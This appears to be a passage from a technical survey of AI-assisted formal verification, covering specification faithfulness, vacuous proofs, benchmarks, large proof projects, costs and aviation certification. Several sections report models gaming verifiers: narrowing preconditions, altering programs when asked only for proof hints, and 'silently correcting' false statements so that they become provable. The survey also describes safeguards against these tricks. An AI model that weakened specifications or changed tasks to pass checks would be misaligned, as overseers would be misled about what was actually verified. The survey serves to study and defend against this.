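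Showing a model existing code can make its specifications less faithful to the requirements. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), three models wrote specifications for the verifier Frama-C from a requirement and an incorrect implementation of it. A specification faithful to the requirement should have made verification fail and exposed the fault. For each model, only about a quarter of the results were right. More capable models wrote more specifications that Frama-C could process, but the faithfulness of the specifications did not improve as much. FORGE has a similar risk because it generates its contracts from the Java code.

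In the extreme case, the specification repeats the program. An author could define a function `Smallest` that skips the last sensor, and then require `Nearest` to return `Smallest(d)`. A program that also skips the last sensor would satisfy this specification. Thakur, Lee and colleagues wrote the reference specifications for the 161 Lean problems in *CLEVER* by hand, partly to avoid revealing the implementation in this way.

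### Assumptions that no input satisfies

If no input can satisfy the preconditions, every postcondition follows, because there is no case in which it could fail.

Suppose one engineer adds a precondition to `Nearest` that every reading is at least 20 millimetres, the sensors' minimum range. Another adds that the first reading is 0, because the first position in the array is reserved for a test signal. Each condition is sensible alone, but no array satisfies both. Dafny would then accept any body, including one that returns 42.

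If a verified function calls `Nearest`, Dafny reveals the mistake by failing to prove the precondition at the call. The mistake goes undetected if all the calls come from unverified code, such as a sensor driver written in C.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. One step in a solution used the equation $3^x = 5$, which is true for a real number $x$ of about 1.46. The researchers changed a 45 in the step to 51, which made the reasoning invalid. Kimina then declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false claim became provable. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly declared $x$ to be a real number.

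The benchmark contains 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as correct, each paired with an altered version that should be invalid. Eight systems translated both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover can prove the translation of an invalid step, the system that translated it has changed the step's meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

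All four specialised translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, had the highest rate on the three hardest of the four datasets. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made such corrections much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training translators to produce correct Lean proofs also teaches them to turn false statements into provable ones.

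The same habit would do harm in software, because silently correcting a mistaken requirement hides the mistake and may replace the requirement with a different one that nobody chose. If the translation is faithful, the verifier may expose the mistake. Cornish and colleagues suggest extending their method to program specifications but have not yet done so.

Their benchmark also misses some unfaithful translations. A system that translated every valid step as $0=0$ and every invalid step as $0=1$ would get a perfect score.

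### Vacuous proofs

A small slip in a postcondition is enough to make a proof vacuous. This looks like a reasonable attempt at the first postcondition of `Nearest`:

```dafny
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < d.Length ==>
            exists j :: 0 <= j < d.Length && d[j] <= d[i]
```

In words, for every reading there is a reading that is no larger. This is true of any array, because each reading is no larger than itself. The line does not include the result `m`, so every program satisfies it.

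*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The correct version states that some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. If "some" and "every" are swapped, it states only that for every point, some point has a value at least as high, which is trivially true. Lean's type checker accepts both versions.

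*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several systems translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. The paper's own agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library and see Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the agent's translations as well formed, but only 57.7% were both accepted by Lean and correct in meaning according to two model judges.

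Three human reviewers checked all 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected. A majority agreed that 54 were wrong, so real errors accounted for at least 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two rates. In one wrong translation, a condition was supposed to apply to every loop in a region of the plane, but the Lean version introduced the loop and never used it, so the condition was always true. Errors by other systems included the placeholder `True` and assumptions that made the whole statement vacuous.

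Newer models are much better at this. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same statements in one attempt, without tools. Lean accepted 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's results and 96.0% of Opus 5.5's, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, approved 83.3% of the statements for each model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge.

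These results call for some caution because Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, nobody reviewed the approved translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Textbook theorems are also unusually precise. Requirements for a robot or a truck leave out more, as Patil and colleagues found with Scania's modules.

### Drafts that change the program or the statement

A loop ends when the verifier accepts a program, and a model can get a program accepted by changing the task. If it cannot find the invariants for `Nearest`, it can add the line `requires d.Length == 1`. The program then only has to be correct for arrays with one reading, so Dafny accepts code that always returns the first reading.

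A model asked only to add proof hints to a finished program can change the program instead. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a counter should start at `a+1`, but the model started it at `a` and added an invariant. Even if Dafny accepts the changed program, the proof does not apply to the original.

Models usually rewrite the whole file when they add hints, because hints belong in many places, especially in nested loops, and this makes unwanted changes hard to spot. DafnyPro uses Dafny's parser to remove the hints from each draft, and rejects the draft unless the rest is identical to the original program. According to Banerjee and colleagues, earlier systems used improvised checks that missed some changes, which inflated those systems' scores.

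With this check in place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still verified 86% of the programs in *DafnyBench* within ten attempts, 16 points more than a loop that returned only Dafny's feedback. The gain comes from other parts of DafnyPro, which remove invariants the proof doesn't need and give the model eight general proof tricks, such as stating that a slice covering a whole array equals the array. AxDafny has since scored higher with a newer model.

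With the same parser, Banerjee and colleagues also found that earlier software for removing the hints had damaged 70 of the benchmark's 782 programs so that they no longer compiled. They repaired these programs.

DafnyPro's comparison requires a finished program. If the model also writes the program, the loop can only stop the model from changing the specification, as Wesselink and colleagues do, and ban commands that skip a proof.

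### Formal models that do not match the code

Some verifiers check a formal model of the code rather than the code that will run. This is common for systems that run many processes at once. A proof about the model applies to the code only if the two behave alike.

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, test whether AI can write such models from source code. The models are in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of variables and the actions that change them. The benchmark covers eleven systems, ranging from a simple lock in an operating system to the software that keeps copies of a database consistent. It applies four checks:

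1. The syntax check looks for errors in the TLA+ text.
2. The runtime check has a model checker execute the model.
3. The conformance check compares the model with recorded runs of the real system.
4. The invariant check tests whether the model has the properties the system should have, such as never letting two processes hold the same lock.

For the conformance check, the researchers add logging to the real system and run it. Each log entry records the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. The model checker then tests whether the TLA+ model allows each recorded step.

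SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+* reports that most newer language models scored near 100% on syntax, but the leading ones averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

In one example, Claude Sonnet wrote a model of ZooKeeper, a service whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. Each real server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others, but the model kept the old votes too, so it could count votes that the real system would have discarded. The model also rejected any message from a later election round, whereas the real code advances its own round number and then processes the message, which happens in every election. A proof based on this model would therefore cover some states that never occur and miss others that occur routinely.

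The SIGOPS article attributes such errors to the AI's habit of following textbook descriptions. When the article's team asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a data store that uses the Raft protocol, the result closely followed the appendix of the original Raft paper and reflected little of Etcd's code.

A model of a system can also have most of the right properties without behaving like it. In the 2025 tests, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, since superseded, wrote a model of Etcd that satisfied 92% of the required invariants but matched only 15% of the code's actions. Anyone who checked only the invariants would have thought the system was nearly verified.

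These scores come from general language models with simple instructions. Specula, an agent that the SysMoBench team built for this task, now gets full marks for both conformance and invariants on the current systems. Even full marks cover only the behaviour in the recorded runs. In one test, the runs never used one of a lock's operations, so the conformance check could not test that operation.

### Why repeated search finds the gaps

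A gap in a specification matters more when a model makes many attempts. In the earlier example of `Nearest` without its first postcondition, a correct program still needs a loop, and the model must find invariants that let Dafny verify it. The wrong program is a single assignment and needs no invariants. If the correct drafts keep failing for lack of a proof hint, a model that simplifies its code after each failure may well end up with the assignment, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. The assignment passes, so the verifier loop stops.

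Resampling also stops at the first draft that passes, so it has the same weakness, and the formula for a fallible judge applies. Running the verifier again doesn't help, because a wrong program that passes once through a gap in its checks will pass every time.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows the effect on the same 227 statements. Lean's type checker leaves a very large gap because it tests only whether a statement is well formed.

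| | Without Lean's feedback | With Lean's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Lean | 54 | 203 |
| Also judged faithful | 45 | 127 |
| Share of accepted statements judged faithful | 83% | 63% |

The feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations. Lean accepted 149 more statements with feedback than without it, but only 82 more were faithful, or 55% of the increase. A pass from Lean was therefore weaker evidence of a faithful translation once the model could use Lean's messages to get its statements accepted.

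Long runs were particularly unreliable. Among runs with feedback, 82.9% of those that took one or two steps ended in a faithful translation, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Difficult statements need more steps and would often go wrong anyway, so the length of the search explains only part of this difference. A high step count is still a useful warning sign, and a loop can easily record it.

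*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* provides similar evidence for code. A model writes a specification, then a program, and a verifier checks the program against that specification. Across 400 tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python, the verifier accepted 71% of four models' first programs, but only about 44% also had a specification that covered the whole requirement. The table shows what happened when one of the models, DeepSeek V3.2, repaired its failed programs using the verifier's feedback.

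| | First draft: accepted | First draft: accepted with a complete specification | After repair: accepted | After repair: accepted with a complete specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 34 | 8 | 60 | 11 |
| Java | 76 | 30 | 82 | 31 |
| Rust | 44 | 33 | 68 | 45 |
| Python | 68 | 46 | 71 | 46 |

In C, repair added 26 accepted programs, but only 3 of them had a complete specification. In Rust, 12 of the 24 added programs had one. Over all four models and languages, repair added 148 accepted programs, of which 46 (31%) had a complete specification, compared with 62% of the programs that passed at the first attempt.

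The system froze the specifications before repair began, so the models could not have weakened them. A more likely reason is that tasks with hard code also have requirements that are hard to formalise. Incomplete specifications are also easier to satisfy, so repairs against them succeed more often. A proof against an incomplete specification leaves part of the program's behaviour unchecked, though the program may still be correct. A team with limited time for review could reasonably start with the programs that needed the most repair.

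### Checking the specification

The easiest safeguard is a vacuity check, which tests for contradictory preconditions by having the verifier try to prove something impossible, such as $0 = 1$, from the preconditions alone. If the proof succeeds, the preconditions contradict each other. If it fails, they may still be contradictory. For example, the solver may lack the rules about exponents needed to show that $3^x = 5$ has no solution in the natural numbers. A concrete input that satisfies all the preconditions, such as the readings 5 and 2 for `Nearest`, shows that they don't contradict each other.

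To detect vacuous postconditions, a tool can instead replace the body of `Nearest` with one that returns an arbitrary number. If Dafny still proves the postconditions, they don't constrain the result. Neither test would catch the version of `Nearest` that lacks its first postcondition, because the remaining one still rules out most numbers.

Detecting an incomplete specification takes tests with known wrong answers, as in *Verus-SpecGym*. For example, a test stating that the readings 5 and 2 must not give 5 would expose the missing postcondition. A verifier loop could easily include such tests. Agarwal and colleagues gave their agents three sample tests, all with valid inputs or correct outputs, so the agents had no example of what their specifications should reject. Some wrong answers should stay hidden until the end, since a model could otherwise write a specification that excludes only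 the ones it has seen. More tests found more faults, but with diminishing returns.

An older approach compares several descriptions of the same program. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, start with code, a formal specification and a description in English. Dafny first checks the code against the specification. GPT-4 then tries to rebuild each of the three from one of the others, and a further check compares the rebuilt version with the original:

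| Rebuilt | From | How the system compares the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Specification | Runs both on sample inputs |
| Code | Description | Runs both on sample inputs |
| Specification | Description | Dafny tries to prove them equivalent |
| Description | Specification | GPT-4 compares the texts |
| Description | Code | GPT-4 compares the texts |

The check in the first row is meant to catch weak specifications. If the specification of `Nearest` requires only that the result be one of the readings, GPT-4 might rebuild `Nearest` as a function that returns the first reading, and the sample inputs would show the difference. The system hides the function's name during this step, since a name like `Nearest` would let the model guess what the specification left out.

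On textbook programs, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It also found 6 incorrect programs in a human-written collection. These tests used GPT-4, which is now obsolete, and a current model would probably rebuild correct programs more reliably. But a better model may not help when the English description is wrong or ambiguous, because Clover takes the description as given, and the code and formal annotations can both agree with it perfectly.

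Another option is to make the model write a fuller specification. CodeNova, the system in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, has the model list each requirement separately in plain language, translate the list into a specification, and then check the result for omissions. Average coverage of the requirements rose from 72% to 78%. But the fuller specifications were harder to satisfy, and the share of programs that passed the verifier fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, which a team tracking only its pass rate would see as a step backwards. Because of this drop, the share with both a passing program and a complete specification rose only from 44.1% to 45.6%. It reached 49.1% when the system also repaired failed programs.

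The coverage measure is a useful safeguard where someone has already listed the requirements formally. A solver checks that the model's postconditions imply the listed ones. It also checks that the listed preconditions imply the model's, so that a specification can't score well by excluding valid inputs. With `requires d.Length == 1`, `Nearest` would fail this check, because the listed requirement allows any array with at least one reading.

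Mechanical translation can help a formal model match the code. A translator that follows fixed rules can still have bugs, but it won't describe a textbook protocol instead of the actual program. In the 2025 SysMoBench tests, an agent that translated Etcd's code statement by statement matched 15% of its actions, while one that wrote the model more freely matched 8%. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and even the translating agent relied on the language model for part of the work. Translation is unsuitable for producing the specification, however, because a specification derived from the code repeats the code's mistakes.

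No tool can fully check whether the specification means what people intended. Model judges help, but they can give confident verdicts without good reason. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged 96.9% of the paired test items correctly when it had the full context. When the context was too incomplete to decide, it flagged this in only 28.2% of cases. A judge may therefore approve a postcondition without seeing the definitions it depends on.

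People also find the task difficult. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed only about 70–75% of the time on translations that the model judges had rejected. Three reviewers scored one disputed translation, a statement about groups of matrices, 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The statement is false because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix as zero when no inverse exists, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets all the assumptions but breaks the conclusion. To notice this, a reviewer had to know that convention, which the statement doesn't mention. Lean also confirmed errors in two other translations that most of the reviewers had accepted, including one that was false because it had left out an assumption.

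Reviewing a specification by hand is still more practical than reviewing a whole program, because the specification is usually much shorter. The specification for `Nearest` has three lines, and a reviewer can try them on the readings 5 and 2 to see which results they allow.

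## How large a program the loop can verify, and at what cost

The `Nearest` function needs three lines of specification and three loop invariants, and Dafny's solver completes the proof. Larger programs used to take far more human work. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and access to hardware). As of 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof and 20 person-years of work behind it, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), or 23 lines of proof and about half a person-day for each line of C. The proofs for CompCert, the compiler that Airbus adopted, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

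At those prices, most companies were better off living with their bugs, especially since users bear much of the cost. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, and expects language models to make them cheaper. A model that invents an invalid proof does little harm, because a small checker rejects it and the model tries again. Engineers might eventually stop reading generated code, as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

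This argument explains why a bad proof wastes only time, but not how much. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how, in 2025, an expert directed Claude Code step by step through about half of a formalisation in Lean, which came to 2,535 lines. The expert thought the work would have gone faster by hand, mainly because of a rare kind of mistake in which the agent misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on them. Lean raised no error because the mistaken definitions were well formed.

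category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof the company did by hand in July 2025, showing that blockchain transactions, once accepted, can pay their fees. The proof took four person-weeks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the company guesses that they could now do over 95% of the work. Philipp estimates that the cost of assurance for his security software has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. His one direct comparison is six hours of supervision against an estimated six weeks of work, which is a factor of 40 if a week has 40 hours.

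### Several functions that rely on each other

A deductive verifier checks a large program one function at a time. Suppose the robot's controller calls `Nearest` to decide whether to stop:

```dafny
method MustStop(d: array<int>, limit: int) returns (stop: bool)
  requires d.Length > 0
  ensures stop <==> exists i :: 0 <= i < d.Length && d[i] <= limit
{
  var m := Nearest(d);
  stop := m <= limit;
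}
```

When Dafny verifies `MustStop`, it ignores the body of `Nearest` and uses only its contract, the preconditions and postconditions. The proof needs both postconditions. Because `m` is one of the readings, the robot never stops without an obstacle, and because `m` is no larger than any reading, the robot never misses an obstacle. If the model had left out either postcondition, `Nearest` would still verify, but `MustStop` would fail even though its code is correct. The fix would be to add the missing postcondition to `Nearest`, which had already passed.

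Single drafts of programs with several functions often fail because the chances of getting each function right multiply. If a model gets each function and its contract right 60% of the time, it gets five right together only 8% of the time, a drop of 87%. The 2025 benchmark *DafnyComp* found a 92% drop when models went from single functions to functions that rely on each other, and this multiplication could account for much of it.

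A loop can avoid the multiplication by keeping the functions that have passed and redrafting only the others, as in the earlier example of a proof with 12 invariants. Changing a function's contract reduces the saving, because it can invalidate the proofs of that function and every caller.

Models also did poorly on *CLEVER*, a 2025 Lean benchmark by Thakur, Lee and colleagues, completing about 1 of its 161 tasks. Each task requires a model to write a specification, prove it equivalent to the benchmark's own, and then write and verify a program. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the benchmark with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and found reference specifications that were arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 tasks. A faithful specification cannot be proved equivalent to an unfaithful one, so a correct specification fails some of those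 tasks. One success would have been a poor result for the early models even on the other 81 tasks, but the benchmark has too many faults to measure newer models well.

The better evidence on single routines is that GPT-5.5 completed 48.5% of *VeriContest* proofs after ten repair rounds, and that Wesselink and colleagues verified 37 published algorithms. Agents have also worked on much more than single routines. Philipp's agents wrote and proved most of a 78,000-line collection, and *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Porting is easier than writing a new proof because the agents start with an argument that is known to work, but the port shows that they can handle a whole compiler.

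### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In the largest project so far, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the formal-methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of existing, human-written code (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The code came from 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software with random inputs.

A random test of this kind, called a fuzz test, has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a block of bytes and feeds it to the library. The testing tool runs it on a great many inputs and watches for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems automatically. For a compiled program $P$ containing one entry point, the theorem has roughly this form:

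$$\forall x:\ \text{size}(x) < 64\text{ MB}\ \Rightarrow\ P \text{ exits normally on input } x.$$

The proof uses the same test but covers every input below the limit, of which there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$, instead of a sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Assertions can make the theorem much stronger. If a test asserts that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, the proof covers that too.

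Taking theorems from existing tests also reduces the risk, discussed in the previous section, that a model writes a specification to suit its own code. Here, engineers chose what to test long before Claude began. But the theorem covers only the parts of the library that the entry point reaches, and a library can return a wrong answer without crashing.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical size of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. seL4 has 23 lines of proof per line of C and establishes a stronger property. The difference in proof length is larger than these ratios suggest, because one line of C usually becomes several instructions. A proof's length is therefore a poor guide to what it establishes.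 Length also matters less than it used to, since no person has to write or read the proof.

A proof attempt gets stuck wherever the code can crash, so the project also served as a search for bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a test with seven planted bugs, random testing missed five. That is a small sample, but random testing can easily miss a bug that depends on a specific value. If a crash needs one particular four-byte value, a purely random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of containing it in the right place. Fuzz-testing tools improve on this by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches, but they can still miss such cases, while a proof has to cover every branch.

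Claude proved that one piece of code, the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format, not only doesn't crash but also follows the public standard, RFC 1950. That standard dates from 1996, so Claude had no part in setting the requirements. Few controllers have a public standard this precise.

The theorems apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set, and running under a formal model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. The source code repairs also help those users, but the theorems don't cover the programs they run, because compiling the same source for a different processor produces a different program.

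*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder x86 programs are to verify. They usually rely on glibc, a C library tuned for speed, which runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before a simple program starts its own code. One routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V setup, while the x86 version has 316, with 45 jumps. The security firms Zellic and V12 began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had published a proof in Lean that covers a complete program, from launch to exit. The proof assumes one particular processor and a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and it allows the program to crash during start-up.

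Checking the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to hold in practice. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this but considers the remaining base huge, because people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved each time.

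### Signal's encryption, down to machine code

A program that never crashes can still leak every message it handles. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code went after a deeper property, the secrecy of messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, divide the system into four parts:

1. An agent writes specifications in Lean, with human guidance.
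2. A formal model defines what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design.
3. A team of agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks it against the approved specification.

The gatekeeper blocks the shortcut of changing the statement to make it provable.

The agents proved four security properties of the procedure that sets up a conversation and the one that keeps changing its keys. Authentication means messages come from the right person. Handshake secrecy means an eavesdropper can't learn the first shared key. Forward secrecy means someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security means the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees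 to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol implementation.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents worked on a small command-line program linked with Signal's reference library, and covered conversations between two people. They did not verify the whole library, and the proofs exclude key generation. Against attackers with ordinary computers, the proofs assume that the cryptographic routines are as strong as cryptographers believe. A separate proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, but only for handshake secrecy. That proof is symbolic, which means it assumes encryption cannot be broken and considers only what an attacker could learn by other means.

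The work took four weeks. To check the specifications, the team put two historical bugs back into test programs and obtained proofs that each violated a security theorem. Testing a specification on known wrong answers like this is more useful than another successful proof, though two bugs are a small sample.

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, put the proofs at over three million lines, while the technical report gives about 6.5 million. The two figures may cover different parts. The 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model matter more, because the proofs depend on them and Lean cannot check whether they are right. They amount to only 0.4% of the larger proof count, but are three times as long as seL4's C code. Other projects can reuse the processor model, so a second program should add much less to review.

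| Project | Code | Who wrote the code | Proof | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | People | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | Correct behaviour |
| Philipp | About 78,000 lines of SPARK | Agents, apart from one component | 49,280 conditions | Mostly no run-time errors |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | People | 180 million lines of Rocq | No crashes |
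| Chaudhuri and colleagues | One program linked with Signal's library | People | 6.5 million lines of Lean | Message security |

In the last two projects, the loop mostly revised proofs rather than the program. These projects show that agents can now verify large existing programs, but not how well a model can write and verify a large program at the same time. Philipp's collection is better evidence for that, although most of its proofs establish properties weaker than correct behaviour.

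### What the money and time go on

Spending on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, has replaced most of the spending on salaries. The clearest published count comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. That is about 460 tokens per finished line, including failed attempts. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the output would cost $60,000, and the text the agents read would cost extra. Proofs about software are more repetitive than proofs in number theory, so they could well cost less per line.

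Poor coordination can waste much of a large budget. The first attempts on Fermat's theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded with a shared platform that kept a graph of how all the statements depended on each other, so that an agent could pick one and work on it alone. Function contracts can similarly let an agent work on one function of a program alone.

Waiting for the checker can take hours, however fast the model writes. If one check takes ten minutes and a proof needs 20 rounds, checking alone takes more than three hours. The platform for Fermat's theorem sped up Lean by storing statements and proofs in separate files, since anything that uses a theorem needs only its statement. In FORGE, Isabelle's failed searches caused most of the variation in checking time.

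A worse problem is that solvers may not finish at all. Galois describes a trade-off between power and predictability. Amazon's cloud service can run a solver on access rules about a billion times a day because the rules fit a very simple logic. Program proofs, by contrast, contain many statements about "every" position in an array, and the solver must guess which positions matter. Each guess can produce new facts that lead to more guesses, so a harmless extra line can turn a two-second proof into a timeout. A timeout gives the model almost no useful information. Wesselink and colleagues eliminated their timeouts by hiding definitions and proving facts separately. A proof assistant avoids most such searches but requires much longer proofs.

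Suppose the engineers later decide that `Nearest` should ignore silent sensors, which return 0. The postconditions and invariants must then change, and so must the handling of the case in which every sensor is silent and there is no nearest reading to return. `MustStop` fails verification until somebody decides what the robot should do in that case. A faster loop would reduce the time spent revising the postconditions and invariants, but somebody would still have to make that safety decision.

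A change that keeps the contract takes less work to verify. If an engineer rewrites the loop in `Nearest` for speed, only the proof of `Nearest` needs repair. Proofs about compiled programs are less protected, because a new compiler version can rearrange instructions everywhere even if the source hasn't changed. If the theorem stays the same, agents can rebuild the proof, and the work required depends on how much of the old proof they can reuse. For a vehicle that gets software updates over 15 years, maintaining the proof could easily take more work than producing the first one.

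Human attention is now the scarcest resource. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the formal model and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Signal's 26,000 trusted lines support their argument. AlphaProof Code's agents helped by flagging about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. Keles notes that researchers used to spend years examining systems like seL4 and still found bugs. Agents may have increased the volume of verified software a thousandfold, but the number of qualified reviewers has not grown to match.

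### Timing, rounding, concurrency and physics

Some of the properties that matter most in a vehicle or a robot fall outside what these verifiers normally check. The robot's stopping distance brings several of them together. If it moves at speed $v$, brakes at rate $b$, and takes at most time $T$ from a sensor reading until the brakes act, it needs

$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop before a fixed obstacle. At 1 metre per second, with $T = 0.1$ seconds and $b = 2\ \text{m/s}^2$, that is 0.35 metres, so the engineers would call `MustStop` with a limit of at least 350 millimetres. Dafny can prove that the function compares the readings with the limit correctly. Everything in the formula comes from somewhere else.

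**Timing.** Dafny proves that the loop in `Nearest` ends, but not that it ends within $T$. Many of AxDafny's verified programs exceeded their contests' time limits for the same reason. Engineers use a separate tool to compute the worst-case execution time from the compiled code and a model of the processor, and the proof can help by limiting the number of passes. With 16 sensors the loop runs 15 times, so if each pass takes at most 40 processor cycles, the loop needs at most 600 cycles, or 6 microseconds at 100 MHz. Real processors keep recently used data in fast memory, so the time of a single pass is hard to predict and the estimate is often far too high. A further analysis must show that all the tasks sharing the processor meet their deadlines together. Tools for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, can check deadlines in a model of the design.

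**Floating-point arithmetic.** Computers round most fractions. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, so a controller that advances its clock this way and waits for it to equal 1 would wait forever. Dafny's `real` numbers are exact, so a proof that uses them can be valid while the running program is wrong because it rounds. The underwater governor's Isabelle model has the same weakness because it uses real numbers for speeds and distances. The simplest remedy is to avoid fractions, as `Nearest` does by measuring in whole millimetres. Where that isn't practical, engineers can prove a limit on the accumulated rounding error and add it to the safety margin. Flocq, a library that *CompCert4Lean* cites, supports such proofs in Rocq.

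Concurrency makes verification harder because the steps of different threads can mix in any order. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. Model checkers deal with this by checking a simplified design, which carries the faithfulness risks already described. Another approach gives each thread permission to change certain data, so that a verifier can check the threads one by one. The paper that Galois had Claude formalise develops a theory of this kind. The Anthropic–Theorem proofs and Zellic's proofs both avoid the problem by allowing only one thread.

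Agents are already useful for finding concurrency faults. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which thread acts first. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real but say such a run doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

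**Physical dynamics.** The braking rate $b$ depends on the tyres and the floor. On a wet floor it might fall to $1\ \text{m/s}^2$. The robot would then need 600 millimetres to stop, so even a verified controller with a limit of 350 millimetres would hit the obstacle. Provers for hybrid systems, such as KeYmaera X, can handle differential equations and program steps together and could derive the formula for stopping distance, but they still take $b$ as an assumption. Engineers estimate $b$ with track tests and look for overlooked situations in simulators like those in the driving studies. They can also add a monitor that compares the measured braking with the assumed value and lowers the robot's top speed when the two differ.

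## What certification requires beyond a passed proof

Suppose Dafny has proved the robot's `Nearest` and `MustStop`, and engineers have measured the braking rate and worst-case running time. An assessor, the independent expert or authority who decides whether a product is safe enough to enter service, would still ask for much more. If the controller were aircraft software at DO-178C's strictest level, its developers would have to meet 71 objectives, and the proof would help with only some of them.

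*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recognises DO-178C and several companion documents. One companion, DO-333, covers how formal methods can meet some of DO-178C's objectives. Another, DO-330, covers the tools developers rely on.

### Traceability, independence and coverage

DO-178C treats a program as the end of a chain of requirements, which AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes level by level. For the robot, the chain might look like this:

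| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The robot stops before it hits an obstacle |
| High-level requirement for the software | The software commands a stop when any reading is 350 millimetres or less |
| Low-level requirement for one component | `Nearest` returns the smallest reading |
| Source code | The body of `Nearest` |
| Executable object code | The instructions that the robot's processor runs |

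Traceability means that an assessor can follow links through this chain in both directions, to check that every requirement has code and to find code that no requirement calls for. At AUMOVIO, comments in the code cite requirement numbers, while the full texts are stored in a separate system. Zinovyeva and colleagues joined the two so that the model's prompt contained each requirement in full. A link only records where the author meant to implement a requirement, so somebody still has to check that the code there fulfills it.

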